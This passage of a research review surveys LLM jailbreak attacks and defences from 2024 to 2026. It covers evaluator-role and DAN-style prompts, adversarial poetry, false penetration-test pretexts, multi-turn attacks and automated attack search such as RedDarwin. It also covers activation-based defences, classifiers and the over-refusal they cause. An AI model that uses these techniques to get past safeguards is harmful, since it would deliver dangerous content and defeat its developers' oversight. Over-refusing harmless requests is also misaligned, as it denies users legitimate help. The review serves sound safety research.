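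Zhou and colleagues also tested prompts. They wrote natural-sounding variations of harmful requests and used Llama 2 7B to pick the version that best preserved the task features and least activated the defence features. These prompts succeeded on 58.6% of requests with Llama 2 13B and 51.2% with the 70B version. When they chose from the same pool according to which prompts had worked on the 7B model, the rates were 47.8% and 40.5%. This is fairly good evidence that internal signals can help an attacker select prompts, at least within one model family.

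### The Posterior Attack

The Posterior Attack also exploits an internal property of the model, its ability to judge safety, but doesn't require access to the model's internals. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to recognise harmful text. The attacker sends one query, asking the model to act as a safety evaluator and say what reply would count as unsafe. The attacker reads only the answer, so the attack is black-box and behavioural. Hoang and colleagues measure the ability to judge safety by asking models to classify requests as harmful or benign.

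They use Bayes' theorem to argue that better judgement makes a model easier to attack. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a request. Let *J* be the rate at which it flags harmful replies divided by the rate at which it wrongly flags harmless ones. The probability that a flagged reply really is harmful is then

$$B = \frac{Jp}{Jp + 1 - p}$$

Suppose *p* is 1%. A poor judge that flags 60% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones has *J* = 2, so *B* is about 2%. A judge that flags 99% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones has *J* = 99, so *B* is 50%.

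The formula correctly describes what happens when someone collects a model's replies and keeps the flagged ones, but it does not show that a model will write such a reply when asked to imagine one. A perfect judge has *B* = 1 because everything it flags is harmful, yet it could still refuse every such request. The claim that safer models are easier to attack this way therefore depends on the experiments.

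Across 30 open-weight models, accuracy at judging safety correlated with the attack's success rate at 0.80. Newer and larger models tend to be better at both judging safety and following complicated prompts, so the correlation could reflect general ability. To test for a causal link, Hoang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve or degrade the judgement of four models, while their scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The effect was clearest in Llama 3.1 8B, where better judgement raised the success rate from 81.1% to 90.3% and worse judgement lowered it to 24.4%. The other three models moved in the expected direction, but degrading their judgement lowered the success rate by only 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. The training may also have changed how Llama responds to any prompt that casts it as an evaluator, which would weaken the attack for a different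 reason.

The full prompt combines a permissive DAN-style system prompt, the evaluator role and the question about an unsafe reply. Hoang and colleagues tested these parts separately on 520 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Model | Plain request, permissive system prompt | Question alone | Role and question | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 2.3% | 93.7% | 78.7% |
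| GPT-5 Chat | 0.4% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.2% | 66.0% | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning effort | 82.5% | 0.6% | 39.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8% | 18.8% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% | 30.8% | 93.7% | 99.2% |

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the attack's success comes from the system prompt, which is unrelated to the theory. The evaluator role accounts for most of the success on GPT-4o and Qwen, but reduces it on GPT-5. The results show that the attack was strong on models released up to early 2026, but not that it works for a single reason.

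Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. It cut the attack success rate on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 98.7% to 0.2%, apparently because the model recalled its safety rules before answering. But on Qwen 3.6 35B, turning reasoning on raised the rate from 43.5% to 95.2%.

### Internal objectives compared with output objectives

Speed is the best-supported advantage of optimising prompts against internal states, although most of the evidence comes from Subspace Rerouting on very small models. It is less certain that these attacks succeed more often. Activation-Guided GCG was better than GCG at avoiding refusal phrases but hardly better at obtaining harmful content. Adding an internal term to the usual loss may be more useful than replacing that loss. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that favoured stronger attention hijacking, and their suffixes worked on more requests.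 Their search still aimed at an agreeable opening, so suffixes that merely changed the subject would tend to score worse.

Suffixes found this way also transfer poorly. Winninger and colleagues tried suffixes from each of their four models on the other three, and in six of the twelve combinations none worked. The highest success rate was 33%, for suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B tried on Qwen 2.5, which answered 12% of harmful requests without any attack. This is expected because a direction in one model's activations has no meaning in another's, unlike an opening such as "Sure, here is". Zhou and colleagues got better transfer with fluent prompts and closely related models.

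No one has shown that these searches work on large models. Subspace Rerouting was tested only on models with up to 3 billion weights, and Cakar and colleagues ran Activation-Guided GCG only on Llama 2 7B. Their experiments on larger models used Soft-GCG with an ordinary output loss, although their abstract mentions larger models resisting attacks on activations.

Weak baselines also make the comparison harder. Cakar and colleagues ran GCG for 200 steps, while its inventors used 500, so the 200-step result shows which loss makes faster progress early on, but not which one ends up ahead. GCG has also improved. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success in less time from running several short searches and continuing only the promising ones.

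In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) point out that researchers usually test each new search method with different models, settings and losses, which makes it impossible to tell which change helped. Their software lets a researcher change the loss while keeping the model, search method and computing budget fixed, and it includes losses based on activations and attention. When they compared 14 search methods with equal computing budgets, some little-used methods beat the usual defaults. An attack may therefore beat standard GCG because of its search method rather than its loss.

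## 2024 to 2026: defences that use internal states

Early defences checked prompts for odd text or changed the prompt before the model read it. Once researchers could measure signals of harmfulness and refusal inside a model, they began to use them in defences. Some defences changed how a model represents harmful answers or trained it to refuse even when its main refusal signal is missing. Others adjusted or monitored activations while the model ran.

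A defence can score well on attacks just by making a model refuse more often. Most of these studies therefore also tested defences on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest is a widely used set of such requests.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) describes a defence meant to make harmful answers hard to produce even after an attack has got past the model's refusal. It disrupts the activations that arise while the model processes or writes harmful text. The training covers harmful answers rather than attacks, so developers don't have to predict which attacks people will use.

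Training adjusts a copy of the model using two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often with the requests removed, because a request could make the model refuse and keep it from representing the harmful content. The other contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, plus refusals in the case of Llama 3. If $h$ is the original model's activation at a chosen layer and $h_{cb}$ the copy's, the losses on harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$ are

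$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h_{cb}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\|h(x_r) - h_{cb}(x_r)\big\|$$

The first loss falls to zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). If the copy produces (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the loss is high. If it produces (4, −3), the loss is zero. The second loss penalises any change on ordinary text. At step *t* of *T*, training minimises

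$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

It starts by only disrupting harmful text and ends by giving both losses equal weight.

Zou and colleagues gave the opening of a harmful answer to two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with circuit breakers and one without. The two versions' activations were similar at layer 5 but diverged sharply starting at layer 10, the first layer the training targeted. This happened while the models were still processing the supplied text, but with another prompt, on Mistral 7B, the disruption began only after the model had started generating text.

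The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests. R2D2 is a version of Mistral that its developers had trained against GCG.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
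| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering away from refusal | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 did slightly better than the circuit-breaker version against GCG, the attack used in its training, but much worse against the others. It also lost more of its ability to follow instructions, scoring 6.00 on a standard test, compared with 7.60 for the original Mistral and 7.53 for the circuit-breaker version. The circuit-breaker training included none of these attacks, although the researchers chose its settings using ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set.

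The protection was less general across types of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm at a time, the models resisted requests in that category best. Training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, gave less protection against other categories than training on a broad one. The defence also made Llama refuse more harmless requests, with the share rising from 2.2% to 6.2% in a test based on real conversations.

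Later attacks were more successful. Automated Crescendo conversations and Best-of-N each jailbroke a model with circuit breakers on more than half of requests. Zou and colleagues had claimed protection only for single-turn conversations, a claim that covers Best-of-N but not Crescendo. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate with embedding attacks and concluded that the original tests may have overestimated the defence.

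### Training without the refusal feature

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written jailbreaks all moved activations roughly away from the refusal direction on three models. Restoring the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests made all four attacks much less effective, which they take as evidence that the attacks share a mechanism. But adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might also stop an attack that worked in some other way.

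If attacks do weaken this signal, a developer can train the model to manage without it. Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT) shows the model harmful requests and trains it to refuse them while the refusal feature is missing from its activations. Let *H*(*x*) be the activations for request *x*, *R* the refusal feature at each layer and *p* the probability of removing it. For harmful requests *x* with refusals *y*, and harmless requests $x'$ with helpful answers $y'$, the loss is

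$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H(x)-R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x', H(x'))\big]$$

The first term trains the model to detect other signs that a request is harmful. The second preserves ordinary refusals, and the third preserves helpful answers. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

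Most adversarial training searches for a damaging change to the input or activations at every step, which is slow. ReFAT instead uses the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Training gradually changes the model's activations, so Yu and colleagues recomputed the difference every four steps from 32 requests of each kind.

The table compares versions of Llama 3 8B. Latent adversarial training searches for activation changes that make harmful replies more likely. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes gradients.

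| Training | Forward and backward passes | GCG ASR | PAIR ASR | ASR with refusal feature removed | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1, 1 | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 2,566, 6 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11, 11 | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 1.5, 1 | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |

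Ordinary refusal training on the same examples barely changed the results, so ReFAT's gains came from removing the feature rather than from training on more refusals. Latent adversarial training worked better against GCG but needed about nine times as many passes. ReFAT also lowered GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6% on Mistral 7B and from 61.4% to 11.6% on Gemma 7B.

The effect on harmless requests was small. The share of XSTest requests answered fell by four percentage points on Mistral and half a point on Gemma. However, the training data included 150 other XSTest examples, so the models had been trained on the same kind of request.

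ReFAT's resistance to losing the refusal feature is the least surprising result, because the model trained under that condition. The test does not cover the other independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Some GCG prompts still worked, including ones that made Llama reply in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal feature from a wider range of language, because the ordinary instructions they used looked very different from these prompts.

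### Repairing a single weakness

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it when it is put in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to fix this weakness by finding the attention heads involved. They reworded 100 harmful requests 20 times each and separated the cases where the past tense worked from those where the model refused both versions.

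For each pair of prompts, they estimated how much each of the model's connections contributed to the difference in its response. The estimate multiplies the change in a component's activation by the average gradient along a straight path between the two runs. They picked out heads that appeared among the important connections only when the jailbreak worked. Switching these heads off lowered the ASR by 4 to 13 percentage points, while switching off random heads lowered it by 1 or 2.

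ASGuard adjusts the heads more finely. If *H* is a head's output, it learns a list of multipliers *s* and replaces the output with

$$H' = H \odot s$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. An output of (4, 2, 1) with multipliers (0.5, 1, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0). Training first adjusts only the multipliers, to make refusals more likely on the jailbreak prompts. It then fixes them and fine-tunes the model's weights on refusals. The developer finally removes the multipliers, leaving a model that has learned to refuse without relying on the original heads.

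Park and colleagues compared ASGuard with circuit breakers on four models. They measured unnecessary refusals on harmless prompts chosen to be difficult for models.

| Model | Past-tense ASR: original, circuit breakers, ASGuard | Difficult harmless prompts refused: original, circuit breakers, ASGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42%, 0%, 8% | 28.9%, 84.8%, 66.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51%, 47%, 8% | 12.9%, 13.1%, 70.5% |
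| Gemma 2 9B | 38%, 36%, 19% | 70.5%, 71.1%, 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28%, 20%, 9% | 43.5%, 43.1%, 69.2% |

ASGuard greatly reduced the success rate of the past-tense attack on three models and halved it on Gemma, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But it made every model refuse many more harmless prompts. In the paper, ASGuard has the best combined score for safety and usefulness on every model except Gemma, but that score hides how much these refusals increased. The protected Qwen model would be far less useful than the original to someone whose harmless question sounds suspicious.

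The Llama model protected against past-tense prompts also became more resistant to other attacks. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for GCG and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, another jailbreak. The repair may have affected a mechanism these attacks share, or it may have made the model more cautious in general, as the results on harmless prompts suggest.

In this comparison, circuit breakers stopped the attack completely on Llama but made the model refuse most difficult harmless prompts, and they changed little on Qwen. The settings may have suited some models better than others, so the table is not a fair test of circuit breakers at their best.

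### Adjusting activations during generation

ReFAT and ASGuard add no work once training is over, but Xu and colleagues point out that every new model needs its own round of fine-tuning. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, leave the weights alone and adjust activations while the model replies. Their method also needs no refusal direction. It monitors how widely attention is spread at one layer, using normalised entropy:

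$$E = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attention that goes to token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. *E* is 1 if four tokens receive 25% each, and 0 if one token receives all the attention.

Some prompts naturally lead to more diffuse attention than others, so TERM averages the entropy over the last part of the prompt and uses it as a baseline. During the reply, it measures how far the entropy rises above this baseline, scales the result and converts it to a number $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1. It then keeps a running average,

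$$C_t = \rho\,C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t$$

where ρ sets how long past values matter. A single unusual token has little effect, but a lasting change raises $C_t$.

This number controls how much the layer changes the residual stream. If $h_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the vectors entering and leaving the layer, TERM replaces the output at recent tokens with

$$h'_{\mathrm{out}} = h_{\mathrm{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\mathrm{out}} - h_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\ 1-\beta C_t)$$

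When $C_t$ is near zero, the layer works almost normally. The method can also weaken an update or reverse it. For example, if β = 3 and $C_t$ = 0.5, then $\omega_t$ = −0.5, and an update of (2, −1) becomes (−1, 0.5).

Dang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, AutoDAN, ciphers and translation. On average across the seven, the share of attacks that failed rose from 38.1% to 97.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 41.4% to 98.4% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 30.3% to 89.3% on Gemma 2 9B. Refusals of harmless requests fell, from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama. Llama kept 94.3% of its normal speed.

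Removing parts of the method easily upset the balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. Without the prompt baseline, Llama refused 77.8% of harmless requests, and without the running average it refused 83.4%. When TERM could weaken updates but not reverse them, only 41.7% of the attacks failed, close to the result with no defence.

Dang and colleagues observed that reversing a layer's update moves activations towards refusal on harmful requests and away from it on harmless ones, but the reason is unclear. They also chose the layer to monitor by comparing harmful requests with school mathematics problems, which differ in much more than harmfulness.

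The gains were smaller on some other models. On Qwen3 8B, the share of failed attacks rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%. On Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 42.7% to 63.3%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8.7% to 11.7%. Dang and colleagues left multi-turn attacks and attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### Detecting attacks from activations

A defender can also read activations without changing them. In the circuit-breaker study, Zou and colleagues trained probes to recognise activations from harmful answers and stopped the reply as soon as a probe flagged a token. Across five settings on Mistral, this cut the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe and 14.3% with a small neural network. Circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. The attacker did not know about the probe, which made the test easier for the defence.

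Many detectors check only the last token of the prompt. To test whether this is the best position, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied activations from a request about making a bomb into one about making a cake, one position at a time, and checked whether the model refused the cake request. Across 40 such pairs, the effect was strong at the harmful word and at the tokens just after it, where it peaked in the middle layers, and weaker at the end of the prompt.

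An adversarial suffix can weaken the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but it cannot change the activations at the request's tokens, which come before it. SALO, Hu and colleagues' detector for such suffixes, therefore reads the raw activations of every prompt token across a window of layers. A small network scans these activations for patterns spanning three layers and two to five tokens, and keeps the strongest response to each pattern. Averaging the responses instead reduced detection of AutoDAN on Llama from 100% to 0%, apparently because the signal occupies only a few positions.

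SALO was trained on about 5,500 prompts, after those marked as jailbreaks were removed. Its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless XSTest requests, and it was then tested on attacks it had not been trained on. The table shows the share of these attacks that SALO and a linear probe detected.

| Model | Prefilling: SALO, probe | GCG: SALO, probe | AutoDAN: SALO, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
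| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4%, 96.5% | 88.3%, 82.9% | 98.8%, 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.4%, 68.1% | 96.5%, 71.0% | 98.8%, 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8%, 87.3% | 85.4%, 64.2% | 100.0%, 98.8% |

SALO generalised well to all three attacks, and its advantage was clearest on Mistral. A perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt but at most 67% of AutoDAN prompts, so a service could use the filter alongside SALO. SALO's success on AutoDAN is harder to explain than its success on GCG, because AutoDAN can put its text before the harmful request, where it can change the request's activations.

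False alarms may matter more in practice than these detection rates suggest. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of other requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 95 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary requests than on XSTest, but they did not report a rate for ordinary requests.

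SALO also depends on the model recognising harm. A request in Base64 that the model cannot decode may leave no signal for SALO to detect. The method needs access to activations, so only someone running the model can use it. Hu and colleagues have not established whether their choice of layers works for models with 70 billion weights or more.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

An attack may fail against a new defence only because nobody designed it for that defence. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a version of GCG that tried to evade SALO. The detector still caught 84.3% of the prompts, and the attack obtained harmful answers on 7% of requests. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one adapted attack on a small set of prompts. Adaptive attackers have defeated some published detectors and defenders have rebuilt them, as Derya and Sunar (2026) describe in *Revisiting JBShield*.

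In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers. The defences were of four kinds, ranging from protective prompts to training against known attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

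Those papers had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or a general search method with a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs attackers who know how the defence works, adapt their methods to counter it and use considerable resources. They gave their own attackers large budgets, so their results show that the defences can fail, but not what resources an ordinary attacker would need to defeat them.

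## 2025 and 2026: attacks on deployed closed and open models

A company that runs a closed model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can filter inputs and outputs and close suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces neither obstacle, so the attacks that matter in practice are very different for closed and open models.

### Poems, pretexts and conversations

Some attacks on closed models still need no search program or technical skill. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent each poem once, with no follow-up. Using the default safety settings, they tested 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. A later article in The Indian Express gives the number of systems as 31.

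The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, six were about hacking, and the rest were about manipulation or loss of control over AI systems. Each poem set a short scene and ended with an explicit instruction. In a harmless example from the paper, a baker guards a secret oven and the last lines ask how to make a layered cake. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 62%, and it was above 90% for some companies' models.

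Because the twenty handmade poems might have been unusually good, Bisconti and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark into verse, using the same instructions each time. These poems succeeded about 43% of the time. How much the verse added is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives up to 18 times the success rate of the prose requests and its introduction gives three times. A large ratio can also come from a very low starting rate, since an 18-fold increase could be a rise from 1% to 18% or from 5% to 90%.

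Three open-weight models judged the replies by majority vote. All three were also among the 25 models tested, and one had written the verse. Human annotators labelled 600 replies and agreed strongly with the judges. But a reply could count as unsafe for complying with a harmful request even if it contained no usable instructions. The results are therefore good evidence that verse prevents refusals, but weaker evidence that the answers would help anyone do harm.

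The main comparison was between verse and the original requests, with no plain rewording as a control, so the effect may come from metaphor or from any unusual phrasing. Bisconti seems to agree, telling The Indian Express that poetry is "just one example" of a change in style that gets past safeguards. Wei and colleagues would call this mismatched generalisation, because safety training covers fewer styles of writing than the model can read.

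Researchers at LayerX, a security company, found that Claude would attack a network if they falsely claimed to be testing its defences with a simulated attack. This pretext still worked weeks after LayerX reported it. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse such requests, but security staff make them too, so refusals would also deny help to defenders.

Other attackers spread the attack over a conversation, as in Crescendo. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for conversations. The rate was more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for three Amazon models. A model that resists single prompts such as poems may be easy to break in a longer exchange.

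### Classifiers around the model

A company can also place a classifier around its model. This is a separate program, often another language model, that reads the user's prompt, the reply or both, and blocks harmful content. It has its own weights, so an attack that suppresses refusal in the main model leaves it unchanged. The attacker has to get past both:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{classifier misses it} \mid \text{model complies})$$

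If a jailbreak makes the model comply 90% of the time and the classifier misses 5% of the resulting replies, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. But the classifier's miss rate depends on the attack. A request for a reply in an obscure code might get past the model's refusal training and also make the reply unreadable to the classifier, which would then miss far more than 5%.

Classifiers are most useful against long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker with a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of 50 steps would have an 8% chance of finishing. Companies therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

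Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, checks both prompts and replies. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that Anthropic tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported that the ASR fell from 86% to 4.4%. By that measure, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A test on fixed prompts does not cover attackers who adapt. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

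OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 with several classifiers. The first quickly checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the content and blocks anything in a high-risk category. On Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the family, OpenAI also monitors activations as the model writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the reply while a separate check, added to limit false alarms, determines whether to continue. This monitoring resembles the probes that researchers had tested on open-weight models. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

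OpenAI also measured how much these layers add. It ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 processor. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards in place at the time | 10.0% |
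| Same jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak bypassed the model's own refusals with almost no loss of ability, so stopping it depended almost entirely on the outer layers. The 0% result applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had already studied when it made the fixes.

Other figures in the system card support this. Without the outer safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Its share of safe replies to the most serious biology prompts fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%, while the share of harmless biology prompts it answered rather than refused rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. The refusal training had become a little more permissive, while the classifiers around it had become stricter. OpenAI acknowledges that those classifiers hinder some legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

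A company can also look for patterns in an account's activity after the model has answered. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic used this method to discover that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. This does not undo the harm from earlier replies, but it can stop an attacker who needs the model's help for weeks.

### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

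AISI tested Sol's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI changed them in response to the findings. By OpenAI's account, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acts with little supervision, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability.

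Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that enforces them, and it could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would have to guess why a prompt had failed and might lose an account while trying. "Within hours" therefore describes how quickly experts can break the system with the company's help, and is not an estimate for criminals.

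Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI had made a comparable finding about GPT-5.5 a few months earlier. The Decoder reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's final fix.

Six hours is still an improvement on some older systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies said that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although testers had eventually broken every system. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, which would explain why equally capable models can differ so much in resistance.

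In July 2026, FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI security, reported very large differences between four closed models. It combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen with an expert's help, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested every attack on each model with requests about weapons, explosives and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these domains.

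| Model | Universal jailbreaks found: random, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63, 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18, 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0, 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0, 0 | More than $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attacking Grok in its weakest domain cost only $24. On Gemini, expert-guided combinations produced a universal jailbreak 46% of the time, compared with 1.8% for random combinations.

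The zeros did not come from the hardest possible test, a deliberate choice that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The attacks combined known techniques, while a real attacker can adjust the prompt after a refusal and try again. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had already reported in June that someone got round Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions within days of its release. That report is compatible with the zeros, because a single bypass need not be universal and Anthropic may have fixed it by July.

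### Models that search for attacks

PAIR and later systems used one language model to revise prompts for attacking another, but the procedure around the attacker model stayed the same. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) let a model rewrite the procedure as well. It turned 47 published jailbreak methods into short programs that a coding agent could run and edit. The agent, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, could revise a program, combine two or write a new one. It then tested the result on four models, read the full record of what had worked and failed, and tried to improve the program further. RedDarwin kept a new program only if its average ASR was higher than that of the programs it was compared with, such as the ones it came from.

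A weak attack can contain an idea that works well inside another one. RedDarwin therefore chooses programs to combine according to how well their offspring have done. If program *i* has offspring $C_i$, and R(*c*) is the average success rate of offspring *c*, RedDarwin draws a random score for the program from

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{c \in C_i} R(c),\; 1 + \sum_{c \in C_i}\big(1 - R(c)\big)\Big)$$

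and favours programs with high scores. The beta distribution gives numbers between 0 and 1. A program whose two offspring had success rates of 0.9 and 0.7 gets an average score of 0.65. One with no offspring gets 0.5 on average, but its scores vary more widely, so RedDarwin still tries it sometimes.

On 50 AdvBench requests, revision improved 44 of the 47 original attacks and raised their average ASR from 18.8% to 47.3%. One method that replaces words with emoji went from 0.5% to 60.5% after the agent made the puzzle easier to decode and built a story around it. Some of this gain comes from selection, since RedDarwin kept whatever did best on these requests and models. Ma and colleagues therefore tested the strongest programs on 50 requests from another test set, StrongREJECT. The new programs averaged 76.3%, compared with 38.5% for the originals. On three models not used in development,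 the averages were 64.6% and 37.5%.

In the last test, the agent could choose, adapt and rewrite programs but could send the target only ten queries per request. It succeeded on all 50 requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, on 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and on 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Sol, it never needed more than four queries. A single model judged the replies, and Ma and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it received the highest harmfulness score. RedDarwin's limit of ten queries is far below the thousands of attempts per request that Best-of-N allowed, but it excludes the work of developing the programs, which an attacker has to do only once.

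In a small test, the library of programs raised the success rates of two agents. On 20 requests with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 succeeded on 5 (25%) with no library, 10 (50%) with the 47 original attacks, and 15 (75%) with the new attacks as well. For another agent, based on Grok 4.6, the full library raised the rate from 30% to 50%.

RedDarwin's 100% on Sol looks very different from FAR.AI's zero, but the researchers measured different things.

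| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacker | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Experts with inside information about the safeguards | A universal jailbreak for cybersecurity | Found in every round |
| FAR.AI | 1,500 combinations of known techniques | One attack works on over three quarters of requests in a high-risk domain | None found |
| Ma and colleagues | A coding agent with ten queries per request | A harmful answer to one request | 50 of 50 |

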